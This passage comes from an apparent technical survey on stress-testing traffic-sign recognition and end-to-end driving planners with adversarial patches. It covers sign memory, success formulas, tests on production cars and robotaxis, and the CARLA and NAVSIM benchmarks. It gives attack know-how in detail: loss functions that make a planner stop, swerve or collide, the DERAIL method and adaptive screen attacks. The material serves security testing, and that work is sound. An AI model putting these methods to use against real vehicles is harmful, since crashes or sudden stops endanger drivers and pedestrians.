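Wang, Xie and colleagues found that three of the four cars had what they call spatial memorization. Once such a car recognises a sign, it keeps it in memory until it has driven past the sign's position, even if the camera no longer detects it. The trackers in research stacks drop a sign after a fraction of a second or at most a couple of seconds. Manufacturers have an ordinary reason to build in this memory, since a roadside sign leaves the camera's view shortly before the car reaches it.

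To check for the memory, the researchers let a car recognise a sign, took the sign out of view, and watched whether the car still displayed it. A tester who repeats this should rule out a long timer, for example by parking the car after the sign has gone, because a timer will run out while the car stands still but a memory tied to position will not. Driving past the spot should then clear the symbol.

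The memory can also distort the results of a patch test. If the car recognised a clean sign on its last approach and still has it stored, the next run with a patch will look like a failed attack. Similarly, a false sign may seem to work again when the car is only using the stored result. When Ma and colleagues tested their DiffSign pattern on production cars in 2025, they followed a procedure that Wang, Xie and colleagues had recommended. They drove the car away from the site after every trial and made sure that its memory was clear before the next one.

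### Two measures of success

Success rates for single frames do not describe a car with such a memory, so Wang, Xie and colleagues derived two measures that do. Divide the approach into n distance segments, and let fᵢ be the probability that the attack succeeds in segment i. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, because one recognition is enough to store the sign. If the segments are independent, the probabilities multiply:

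SysHA = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one segment. It fails overall only if it fails in all of them, which gives

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

If an attack succeeds 80% of the time in each of five segments, its average success rate is 80%, whether it is a hiding or an appearing attack. For a hiding attack, SysHA is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For an appearing attack, SysAA is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97%. To reach 80% overall, a hiding attack would need to succeed about 96% of the time in each segment, and an appearing attack only about 28%.

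Measured rates can give an even wider gap. Ma and colleagues filmed their false stop sign outdoors and ran the video through the detector YOLO v4. The detector reported a stop sign in 100% of frames in each of the two nearest five-metre segments, then in 93%, 44%, 32% and 17% of frames in the next four, out to 30 metres. These rates average 64%, but SysAA is 100% because success is certain at close range. A hiding patch with the same six rates would have a SysHA of 2.2%.

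Real segments are not independent, since a patch that works at 25 metres will probably work at 20 metres in the same light. This affects the size of the gap but not its direction. Whatever the dependence, a hiding attack with 80% success in each segment can hide a sign on at most 80% of approaches, and an appearing attack with the same rates succeeds on at least 80%. If the tester splits the approach into ten segments and still finds 80% in each, SysHA falls to 11%, so a published figure means little without the segment boundaries.

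Neither formula accounts for when the car recognises the sign. In the 2023 simulation by Wang's group, the redesigned pattern never hid the stop sign between 5 and 10 metres, so its SysHA over the whole approach is zero. Yet at 35 mph the simulated car ran the sign every time, because it was too close to stop when it recognised the sign. Over only the segments beyond the 20-metre braking distance, the product is 0.934 × 0.997 × 1 × 1, or 93%. The full product correctly measures whether a symbol reaches the dashboard, but for braking, a tester should use only the segments in which recognising the sign would still help.

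The same caution applies to false signs. Beyond 15 metres, the YOLO v4 rates above give a SysAA of 1 − 0.56 × 0.68 × 0.83, or 68%. The car would almost certainly store the false sign eventually, but on about a third of approaches only in the last 15 metres.

### A false sign on two production cars

Ningfei Wang, the lead researcher, told UC Irvine that the memory makes hiding a sign harder but makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The 30 combinations all tested hiding, so they could not confirm the claim about faking. In its release, UC Irvine also said the tests showed that stickers can confuse self-driving vehicles and cause unintended braking or speeding. The cars were consumer models that assist a driver, and the researchers measured whether the cars recognised signs, so the braking and speeding are inferred.

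DiffSign tested whether cars on sale would detect false signs. Its developers computed the pattern on YOLO v5, partly because patches computed on that detector had already transferred to production cars. They retrained the detector on Chinese road signs for the speed limit attack and printed their patterns as posters 60 centimetres square for the outdoor tests. They then drove two cars from leading brands past the posters on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side. One car could not detect stop signs, so they concentrated on a false 5 km/h limit and also tested a false "Children Crossing" sign on the other car. A researcher in the back seat watched the car's display and counted a success when the false sign appeared there.

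| | Wang, Xie and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hide a real stop sign or 25 mph sign | Make the car display a 5 km/h or "Children Crossing" sign |
| Attacker's access | Black-box, using two substitute models | Black-box, using YOLO v5 as the substitute |
| Cars | Four | Two |
| Runs | Three for each combination | Ten for each scenario |
| Success rate | 6.67% | 97% |

Each scenario had ten runs, so a 97% success rate is consistent with one failure in 30 or 40 runs. This result is far more repeatable than any in the hiding test, and it is in the direction the formulas predict.

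Sign memory may not have caused the difference, because the attacks, signs and cars also differed. DiffSign also works well against detectors without a memory. Outdoors in sunshine, its false speed limit fooled YOLO v5 in 97.7% of frames and Faster R-CNN, which DiffSign's developers had not used to calculate the pattern, in 84%. At those rates, a car that forgot every sign immediately would still display the false one on most approaches. A weaker pattern would test the memory better. If a pattern has a 17% chance of fooling a car's detector in each of six independent segments, SysAA is 67%, so a car with a memory should show the false sign on about two drives in three. Neither group reported such a test.

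Ma and colleagues' false stop sign fooled YOLO v5 in only 47.8% of frames at night, but they argue that it would still fool a car with a memory every time. This follows from the formula if the pattern works reliably at short range, but they ran their car tests in daylight.

Appearing attacks may also transfer better for a reason unrelated to memory. An image generator can keep the features that most detectors associate with a sign while dropping the ones people rely on. In a digital experiment, images without the word "STOP" still fooled the detector 82% of the time, although only 19% of people saw a stop sign in them. Removing the octagonal shape instead lowered the attack's success rate to 62%. A hiding patch has no such common features to use, so it must disrupt whatever features the unknown detector relies on.

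Some of the false speed limits started from a picture of a real one, with the number replaced by something else, such as a robot. A car might accept any picture like that, even one not computed to fool a detector. The researchers did not test this by driving the production cars past an uncomputed picture of the same kind. In digital tests on YOLO v5, however, success fell to 0.3% when they removed the part of the objective that targets the detector, which is good evidence that the computation mattered there. In their survey of 121 people, 21% took the DiffSign images for the real sign and 41% thought that such an image was likely to appear in daily life, so the disguise works on most people but is far from perfect.

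### Wrong readings before 2020

Production cars had misread adversarial signs several years earlier. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different limit. They worked for Harman, a supplier of car electronics, and had no access to the car's software. They expected fewer than 5% of their patterns to transfer to the car, which would have meant printing a very large number of signs.

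The researchers displayed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees. They then ran the photographs through a classifier that they had not used to compute the patterns on the signs. For each sign, they calculated how often the classifier misclassified the altered version, counting only the positions from which it had classified the clean version correctly. This rate was above 90% for about 100 signs. The researchers picked a final set by hand, printed it at full size and placed it around a test track in the Negev desert, along with clean signs.

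The researchers drove the car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h for several laps and took its readings from the internal data network. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. Some unexpectedly froze the sign-recognition system for about a minute, which the researchers counted as a successful attack. They counted an attack as failed if the car did not react to the sign, since ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response.

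That rule makes the 40% hard to compare with the later 6.67%, because a hiding attack is meant to make a car ignore a sign. The 40% also applies to signs that had passed a demanding selection, not to typical computed patterns, though an attacker can make the same selection with only a television and a camera. To test transfer fairly, a tester should screen the candidates on a second model before printing any.

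### When the car acted on the mistake

A wrong symbol on the dashboard only misinforms the driver, but in a few demonstrations the car also acted on the mistake.

The security company McAfee spent 18 months on attacks that eventually made a 2016 Tesla speed up by itself. Its researchers first computed stickers that made their own classifier misread a 35 mph sign. The same stickers made the Mobileye camera in a Tesla Model S and a Model X read the limit as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers one at a time and found that a single strip of black tape, about two inches long and extending the middle bar of the 3, was still enough. Many people who looked at the sign did not notice the change.

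The cruise control in these cars could take its target speed from the sign. When the driver double-tapped the lever to switch it on, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. The researchers could produce this only the first time the driver engaged the feature, so the attack depended on a particular sequence of events as well as the tape. The tape was not a computed pattern, so this attack is simpler than an adversarial patch and is a useful addition to any patch test.

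A false stop sign can have the opposite effect. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted one into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. At 30 frames a second, that is about four frames, roughly what the open-source trackers described earlier need to confirm a sign. The group also fooled the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance camera. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* describes related tests with projected signs in which 100 milliseconds was long enough, although the attack was easier late in the afternoon and at night. The images were recognisable stop or speed signs, with no computed pattern. The tests show that a car can respond to a false sign that appears so briefly that many drivers would miss it.

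Steering is harder to assess. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on the road could lead a Tesla into the oncoming lane. The researchers also computed an image that turned on the automatic wipers when shown on a television in front of the windscreen. They had far more access to the car than a vandal would. According to the technical paper's abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, they had root privileges, meaning full control, on the Autopilot computer. Morgulis and colleagues, who reviewed the work that year, wrote that nobody had demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions. The result is therefore better evidence of a weakness in lane recognition than of what a stranger with a few stickers could do in traffic.

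### What the manufacturers replied

Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that the lane stickers were "not a real-world concern", because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to do so. It dismissed the wiper test as unrealistic because no driver would encounter a television in front of the windscreen. It also said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the lab's report. The report included a separate attack that used a computer to take over the steering. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability behind that attack in 2017, before the lab reported it.

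McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye of the tape attack in the autumn of 2019. Both companies thanked the researchers, but neither announced plans to fix existing cars. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled these cases. The researchers could not fool the latest camera in a 2020 vehicle, though they described that testing as very limited.

Mobileye defended the older camera in a statement quoted by Beene (2020) in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1 in an automated driving*. The company said that the tape could also fool human drivers, that the system was designed to assist a driver, and that autonomous cars would also use crowd-sourced maps and other safeguards. The first point is only partly convincing, because a driver might misread the digit but would be unlikely to accept 85 mph as the limit on a street where everyone else is doing 35. The last point is the strongest,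 because a map would supply some of that context. Tesla did not answer Beene's questions.

Mobileye's executives offered a different defence, telling Ars Technica that the projected signs were not spoofing, a term they reserve for inputs that a human would not be expected to recognise. An adversarial patch would count as spoofing under this definition. The distinction is fair, but a car that brakes for a projected image can endanger the driver behind it, whatever the attack is called.

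Some of these replies are now out of date. McAfee chose speed limits over stop signs because cars at the time did not yet brake for stop signs, and Tesla now sells a feature that does. Tesla stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, so we can't infer anything about its current software from the tape result. The larger change is that some taxis now have no driver, and Tesla's answer on lane stickers works only if someone is there to take over. McAfee's Steve Povolny told Beene that attackers were unlikely to use such tricks "until we have truly autonomous vehicles", and hoped that companies would fix the flaws by then. According to Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (2026), Waymo now operates in 11 major US cities, and Tesla's Cybercab is in at least seven.

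Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, argued in 2020 that autonomous cars should have to pass a "vision test" covering situations like these.

### Robotaxis with maps and other sensors

A robotaxi such as Waymo's has detailed maps, lidar and radar, which give it more ways than an ordinary car has to notice a missing sign. If the map records a stop sign, a patch that hides the sign from the camera may have no effect, as Shen's group found when it gave its simulated car a map. Even at an unmapped sign, lidar and radar can still detect a vehicle crossing the junction. Nobody appears to have published a test of adversarial patches on a working robotaxi, so we don't know how much protection the map and extra sensors provide.

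The extra equipment helps much less against a sign that should not be there. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) records a demonstration by Jason Carr, who makes online videos. He stood near the edge of a road in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign, and several Waymo cars stopped for him, but nobody was hurt. One car came to a complete halt and later drove on, according to CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*.

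The T-shirt had an ordinary picture of a stop sign on it, so the demonstration provides no evidence about computed patterns. But it shows that a car with a detailed map will still obey a stop sign that the map doesn't include. Waymo has good reason to allow this, because road crews and school crossing guards hold up stop signs that no map could contain. Lidar can confirm that a person is there, but not whether the sign on his chest has any authority. Like a car with a sign memory, a car that accepts a stop sign from either the map or the camera is easier to fool with a false sign than by hiding a real one, because hiding a sign requires defeating both sources rather than just one.

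Manufacturers could make the car act on a sign only when the camera and map agree. This would make false signs less effective, but the car would also ignore real temporary signs. A compromise seems easier for speed limits, since a reading of 85 on a road mapped at 35 is almost certainly wrong and the car loses little by rejecting it.

Companies have said little in public about how their robotaxis handle altered signs. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* reports that Waymo's representative, asked about cybersecurity at a Senate hearing in 2026, said the company takes measures to identify vulnerabilities and assess risks. The senators were mainly asking about remote staff and communications, so the answer should not be taken as a claim about patches.

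There appears to be no record of anyone maliciously using an adversarial patch on a public road. People who want to interfere with robotaxis have used easier methods. One prankster, the subject of a Fortune headline, brought 50 Waymos to one street by ordering rides. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours, a San Francisco Resident Tried* describes a resident who was tired of the cars reversing out of a dead end and put up a home-made "NO WAYMO" sign. Both cases are consistent with the argument by Gilmer and colleagues that attackers will not bother with machine learning when something simpler is available.

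The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful patch might leave little to report. A car that misses a sign at an empty junction drives on, and someone may have peeled the sticker off by the time anyone investigates. Fleet operators are best placed to find such cases. If a map records a stop sign and ten cars fail to detect it in one day, either the sign is gone or something is wrong with its appearance, and the operator can send someone to check.

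## Testing end-to-end planners

In the tests described so far, the detector's output or the dashboard showed whether the car had recognised the sign. An end-to-end planner may output only a path or control commands, with no list of signs. This gives an attacker a more direct target, because a patch can change the path without hiding any object. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because a car that drives through a junction may not have been using the stop sign even without the patch.

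### Aiming at the path

Many end-to-end planners output waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds, which a controller turns into steering, throttle and braking. Because a single network maps pixels to waypoints, an attacker can work backwards through it to compute how a small change in each pixel would move each waypoint. In a modular stack, this calculation usually fails at the tracker, which either keeps a sign or deletes it. Wang's group therefore attacked the detector and worked out separately where on the approach to the sign a missed detection would matter.

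With an end-to-end planner, the loss can describe the path itself. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, used this loss to make a car stop:

stopping loss = (a₁² + s₁²) + (a₂² + s₂²) + … + (aₙ² + sₙ²)

Here aᵢ is waypoint i's distance ahead of the car and sᵢ is its distance to the side. Four waypoints straight ahead at 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres give a loss of 750. If the patch pulls them back to 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, the loss falls to 30 and the car slows to a crawl. To make a car leave its lane, the researchers instead penalised differences between the waypoints' direction and a chosen steering angle, and between the planned speed and a chosen speed. The rest of the objective resembles the one for a detector patch.

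These losses do not refer to signs or any other objects. A patch could push the planned path across the stop line while leaving the stop sign fully visible. The patch need not be on the sign, so testers should also try patches on the road surface, billboards and the backs of other vehicles.

### Checking whether the planner uses the sign

Hiding a stop sign may have little effect on an end-to-end planner. A planner that learned from human driving may still stop because of a line painted across the road, a junction ahead or a car waiting to cross. It may also have learned to ignore stop signs altogether, in which case hiding one would not change its behaviour.

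A tester can find out by driving the same approach with a clean sign and again with the sign removed.

| Clean sign | Sign removed | What this means for a hiding patch |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | Car drives on | The planner depends on the sign here, so hiding it could cause a violation |
| Car stops | Car stops | Other cues are enough, so hiding the sign should do little |
| Car drives on | Car drives on | The planner does not use the sign here, so a violation under attack proves nothing |

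In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) checked whether driving agents (complete driving programs) respond to unpatched stop signs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Of the 27 agents from CARLA's public competition that their software framework supports, only SimLingo stopped for a stop sign and drove on without one. The researchers suspect that many of the others had learned to give stop signs a low priority because the competition penalises running one only lightly. A patch meant to hide a stop sign would seem to succeed every time on an agent that drives past unpatched signs.

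Even SimLingo did not rely on the sign alone. It uses a language model and describes the scene in words, so the researchers could count its mentions of stop signs. With the sign removed, it still reported one about six times per run on average as it approached the junction. The surroundings evidently led it to report a stop sign but did not make it stop. The surroundings at another junction might, so the control without the sign is worth repeating at each test site.

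Developers are trying to make planners give more weight to such objects. For example, the 2026 paper *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes an addition to existing planners. If this kind of work succeeds, more planners will pass the control test, but they may also become easier to mislead with an altered sign.

### The CARLA driving score

Researchers usually judge these planners by a single number, and an attack can be serious without lowering it much. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score as the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction:

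driving score = route completion × p₁ × p₂ × …

Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, hitting a vehicle by 0.60, running a red light by 0.70 and running a stop sign by 0.80. A car that completes the route but runs one stop sign and hits one vehicle scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 48.

This formula had an unwelcome side effect. CARLA reports that competitors learned to end a run early, because each further kilometre risked another multiplication. Version 2.1, introduced in March 2025, adds up the infractions instead. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a stop-sign violation now counts 0.25 and a vehicle collision 0.70, so the same drive scores

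100 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.70) = 51.3

A difference of three points between two studies could therefore come entirely from the version of the formula.

In both versions, running one stop sign on an otherwise perfect route lowers the driving score from 100 to 80. A patch that permanently stops the car a third of the way through the route lowers it to 33, even if nobody is in danger. Ranking attacks by the drop in score would therefore place the permanent stop far above running the stop sign.

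An attack can even raise the score. Suppose a car normally completes its route but hits two vehicles in the second half, scoring 36 under the old formula and 41.7 under the new one. If a patch stops the car halfway, before either collision, the car scores 50. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing the route completion and the number of infractions of each type, with and without the patch.

### NAVSIM and traffic that does not react

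In CARLA, the planner sees the results of its own actions. In NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recordings of real streets, the planner receives the camera images from one moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path while the other vehicles repeat what they did in the recording. The planner gets no new images during those four seconds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that the first version of NAVSIM is best viewed as an open-loop test with simulated scores.

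This design limits patch tests. If a patch makes the tested car brake suddenly, the recorded car behind does not slow down and may run into it. A real driver might have braked in time, so *NAVSIM* (2024) leaves out certain collisions that are not the tested car's fault, such as those that happen while it is standing still. The rule is fair to the planner, but it prevents NAVSIM from measuring the risk of a rear-end collision, one of the main dangers of a false stop sign.

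The second version uses this score, as set out in *FPD-Drive* (2026):

score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2LK + 2HC + 2EC) / 16

The first four factors check whether the car is at fault in a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or crosses the line at a red light. If any of them is zero, the whole score is zero. The terms in brackets cover progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two aspects of comfort.

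The benchmark's score has no term for stop signs. Suppose a car slows correctly for one and gets 0.8 for progress and full marks for everything else. Its score is 15/16, or 94%. If a patch makes the car drive straight through an empty junction instead, its progress might rise to 1 and its score to 100%, even though it ran the stop sign.

The second version also adds a follow-up stage that tests the planner again on computer-generated views, which depend on the planner's first path. Traffic in this stage responds to the car. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the resulting scores agree closely with those from a closed-loop simulator across many planners. This is good evidence that the scores can be used to compare planners in ordinary driving. But a patch may work only from certain distances and angles, so the generated views would have to reproduce it accurately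 for the agreement to hold. A fully closed-loop benchmark such as Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA with reacting traffic, is a better choice for testing an attack that has to keep working throughout the car's approach to the sign.

### Early attacks on steering

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues attacked end-to-end steering before either benchmark existed in its present form. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), they painted black lines, which drivers might take for skid marks, on the road in an early version of the CARLA simulator. They could not compute gradients through the simulator, so they tested different positions and angles by driving the car over the lines and recording what happened. An exhaustive search with two independent lines would have taken 12,960 runs, or about 45 days, for one scenario. They instead used Bayesian optimisation,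 which uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next pattern to try.

The results depended heavily on which quantity the search maximised. The first version pushed the sum of the steering angles over the run as far as possible in one direction. On a straight road, only 1% of the 600 runs then took the car into the opposite lane. When the search instead maximised the total difference from the steering on a clean run, 77.3% did. The sum had failed because the car swerved and then corrected itself, so the angles to the left and right cancelled out.

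With the better objective, 95.2% of runs on a right turn ended in a collision, compared with 7.5% on the straight road and none on a left turn. Because the search concentrates on patterns that work, these figures are not the probability that any one painted line would cause a crash. Attempts to make the car take a different turn at a junction without committing any infraction succeeded 25.9% of the time when the aim was to make it go straight instead of right, and never when the aim was to make it turn left instead of going straight. Most of these experiments used a model trained to imitate people, but painted lines also misled one trained by reward.

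Two other projects of the period, DeepBillboard and PhysGAN, generated images for roadside billboards that made a steering network predict the wrong angle as a car drove past. Both used the network's gradients, as later attacks on planned paths do. But their main measure was the error in the predicted angle, which does not show whether a car would have left its lane.

The size of the error also depends heavily on the method of attack. *UniAda* (2026) altered driving images digitally and changed the steering of a network called CILRS by an average of 29.2 degrees. On the same simulated videos, the one-step attack that Goodfellow's group introduced in 2014 changed it by only about 1 degree. Testing with the older method alone would have missed most of this weakness.

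### When the rest of the car overrules the network

Even an end-to-end planner usually has some ordinary software after the network, which can determine whether a patch has any effect. Wong and colleagues tested three agents from the CARLA competition (TCP, NEAT and Rails) without changing their code. The attackers had white-box access to each network but knew nothing about the software around it.

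Patches placed on the road to stop the car worked on all three agents. For TCP, the researchers also tested a patch of random noise and a patch computed without accounting for how the simulator's lighting changes colours. The car drove over both without stopping, and three repetitions gave the same result. This is a much better control than most tests of detectors include, although it covers only one stretch of road. The researchers switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, so the tests do not show how a printed patch would perform in sun and shade.

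Steering attacks on the driving agents TCP and NEAT failed. The patches shifted the planned direction, but the steering command hardly changed. Both agents compare the direction of their waypoints with the direction of the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards the GPS point if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched this rule off in TCP, the same patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without the rule, probably because its controller smoothed out the error. The researchers estimated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the locations in their test town.

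An open-loop test would have counted the same patches as successes because they changed the predicted path. A test of the whole agent that didn't examine the network's output would have suggested, also wrongly, that the network was robust. The tester needs to record both the path the network proposes and the command that reaches the wheels. An attacker who knew about the GPS rule might do better, for instance by keeping the error just small enough not to trigger it.

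*Beyond Crash* suggests that an attack is more effective when the attacker can adjust it during the drive. The attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car, watches how the victim responds and changes the pattern accordingly. In CARLA, this brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 pairs of routes, and the method worked on both SimLingo and TCP. The attacker can correct errors throughout the journey, whereas a sheet on the road can affect the car only as it passes. Repeat tests should include runs with the screen blank, because a planner may simply follow the car in front.

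### DERAIL and the choice between candidate paths

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, June 2026) reports the most detailed patch test on recent planners. It notes that several leading planners choose from a fixed set of candidate paths, such as "brake gently" or "continue and drift left", instead of drawing a new one. A part of the network called the scoring head scores each path based on the camera images, and the car takes the path with the highest score. In the planners studied, no separate program then checks whether that path would hit anything.

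An attacker can change the planner's choice by changing the order of the scores. Suppose that braking to a stop within 10 metres scores 2.0 and driving on for 40 metres scores 1.6, so the planner brakes. If a patch raises the second score to 2.1, the planner drives on, even though the patch has changed the score only slightly and has not hidden anything.

Picking the highest score is an all-or-nothing step, so it gives the attacker no usable gradient. DERAIL, as the researchers call their attack, replaces it during the calculation with a weighted average of all the candidates, in which higher scores get larger weights:

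average path = sum over candidates v of softmax(β × score of v) × path v

The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and β controls how strongly the weights favour the highest-scoring candidate. With β = 1, the two paths above have weights of 0.60 and 0.40, and the average length is 22 metres. If the patch raises the lower score from 1.6 to 1.9, the planner still brakes, but the average grows to 24 metres. The software can therefore measure the patch's progress before the planner's choice changes. In the test itself, the planner goes back to picking the path with the highest score.

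DERAIL maximises a weighted sum of three terms. In the formulas, aₜ is the distance ahead at waypoint t, sₜ is the distance to the side, and dₜ is the distance between one waypoint and the next:

forward term = average of aₜ − γ × sum of |sₜ|

sideways term = average of |sₜ| + μ × largest |sₜ|

braking term = −(average of dₜ) + λ × sum of (dₜ − dₜ₋₁)²

The forward term favours paths that go far and straight, even if something is in the way. The sideways term favours paths that leave the lane, and the braking term favours short paths with sudden changes of speed. The attacker can use any of these terms without knowing where the other vehicles are or what the correct path would have been.

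The forward and braking terms partly work against each other. When the researchers removed the forward term in a separate experiment, the collision rate fell from 63.3% to 40.5% on the planner DiffusionDrive and from 48.7% to 17.7% on GTRS-Dense. Removing the braking term raised the collision rate on three of the four planners, so a tester who cares only about collisions would probably get a stronger attack without the braking term.

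The first test let the attacker make faint changes to every pixel from the front camera, which is not a patch attack but provides a useful comparison. DERAIL, which targets the planned path, raised the share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive collided from 1.0% to 38.4%. Another attack with the same limit on pixel changes tried only to disrupt the image features inside the network as much as possible, and it left the collision rate at 1.0%.

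### What the DERAIL patch did

For the patch attack, the researchers pasted a computed pattern onto the nearest suitable vehicle between 5 and 10 metres ahead. The patch covered half the vehicle's height and half its width in the image. They computed one patch for each driving log (a continuous recording) and tested it on the scenes in that log. They also tested a random pattern. The table shows averages across about half the logs in NAVSIM's test set.

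| Planner | Candidate paths | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, DERAIL patch | "Success", random patch | "Success", DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 44.8% | 68.7% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 55.2% | 61.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 47.8% | 50.8% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 41.8% | 52.2% |

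The patch had a large effect on DiffusionDrive, and the comparison with a random patch shows that most of this effect came from the computed pattern. The patch affected GTRS-Dense much less. GTRS-Dense's scoring head combines separate predictions about collisions, road edges and other hazards, so an attacker has to shift several scores at once. It also has far more candidate paths, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. GTRS-Dense is not robust in general, since the faint changes to every pixel raised its collision rate to 25.8%.

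The last two columns show why attack success rates can be misleading. Bouzidi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it lowered the planner's NAVSIM score at all. The reported percentages match whole numbers out of 67, which suggests they counted logs rather than single scenes. Almost any change to the images will move a log's average score slightly up or down, so a meaningless pattern "succeeds" about half the time.

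The computed patch's success rate on GTRS-Aug was barely higher than the random patch's, although the computed patch more than tripled the collision rate. GTRS-DP looks easier to attack than GTRS-Aug by success rate, but its collision rate rose by only about one percentage point. The success rate therefore ranks these two planners in the wrong order for crash risk. Counting an attack as successful only if the score falls by a minimum amount would help, but the collision rate with the computed patch minus the rate with a random patch is simpler and easier to interpret.

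Results from a single log are even less reliable. The researchers also report one log in detail. Its collision rates are all multiples of one twelfth, so they probably come from 12 scenes. The researchers write that the random patch left collision rates unchanged on every planner, but their figures for DiffusionDrive show a rise from 16.7% to 25%. That is most likely one extra collision, compared with two for the computed patch.

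All of these patches were digital images on vehicles, and none was printed or placed on a sign. Each patch was tested on the log it was made for, so the results show what an attacker could do with a recording of the exact street and traffic, and probably overstate the effect elsewhere. The attacker had white-box access, and NAVSIM did not feed the results of the planner's first mistake back to it, so the planner could not correct the mistake.

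The position of the patch also matters. On a car 1.8 metres wide, the pattern would be about 0.9 metres across, slightly larger than a typical stop sign, but it was directly ahead and very close. A car at 35 mph has to start braking hard 20 metres from a stop sign. At that distance, a sign 0.75 metres wide fills only about a tenth as much of the image as the patch does at 7.5 metres, so a patch on a sign would have to influence the path with far fewer pixels.

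### Direct evidence on altered signs

Nobody appears to have published a closed-loop test in which an adversarial pattern on a road sign makes UniAD, VAD or TransFuser, three of the most widely studied end-to-end planners, miss or misread the sign. The same seems to be true of DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners. The 2025 simulation in which a car drove past an attacked stop sign at 85 km/h used a detector connected to the brakes, so it was a test of a modular stack.

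Researchers have attacked these planners in other ways. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports black-box attacks on UniAD and VAD in CARLA, run to test a training method meant to resist them. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) exposed the same two planners to vehicles that chose dangerous manoeuvres, and both planners' scores fell sharply. *AD²* disturbed the camera signal of agents including TransFuser. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe an earlier attack on TransFuser that put a patch on a pedestrian's clothes to make the car speed up and hit people. The pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car, so conditions were unusually favourable for the patch.

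The closest thing to a test with a sign is a brief check in *Dynamic Deception*. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues computed a pattern that made the detector YOLOv5 report a stop sign, and disguised it as a red camellia. When they put it on a signpost in place of the normal stop sign, SimLingo stopped much as it would for a real one. This was an appearing attack that transferred from a detector to an end-to-end agent. But the researchers used it only to confirm that the patch worked before their main experiment, and a plain picture of a camellia might have had the same effect.

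In the main experiment, two pedestrians walked beside the road, keeping pace with the car, and each wore half of the computed pattern on their clothes. The car stopped for a supposed stop sign in five of ten runs. It stopped in three when they wore a plain camellia and in one when they wore ordinary clothes. With so few runs, the difference between five and three could easily be due to chance. But on the YOLOv5 detector, the computed pattern succeeded in 32.6% of images and the plain flower in only 0.7%. Computing the pattern therefore made a large difference for the detector but perhaps hardly any for the driving agent. When the pedestrians stood still, or when one walked alone wearing the whole pattern, the car never stopped for it.

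A tester can fill this gap in CARLA, which allows changes to the face of a sign. As a control, the planner must first stop at the clean sign and drive on when the sign is absent. The tester would then compute one patch that pushes the planned path across the stop line and another that hides the sign from a detector, and drive the approach with each at several speeds. Plain and random patches of the same size would show whether the computed patterns matter. NAVSIM is less suitable because it has no penalty for running a stop sign. Its map data also give the state of traffic elements but not their exact positions, so the tester would have to locate each sign before pasting a patch onto it.

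## Testing driving models that read and reason in language

A vision-language driving model produces words as well as a path or command. This makes its mistakes easier to follow but gives an adversary two ways to attack it.

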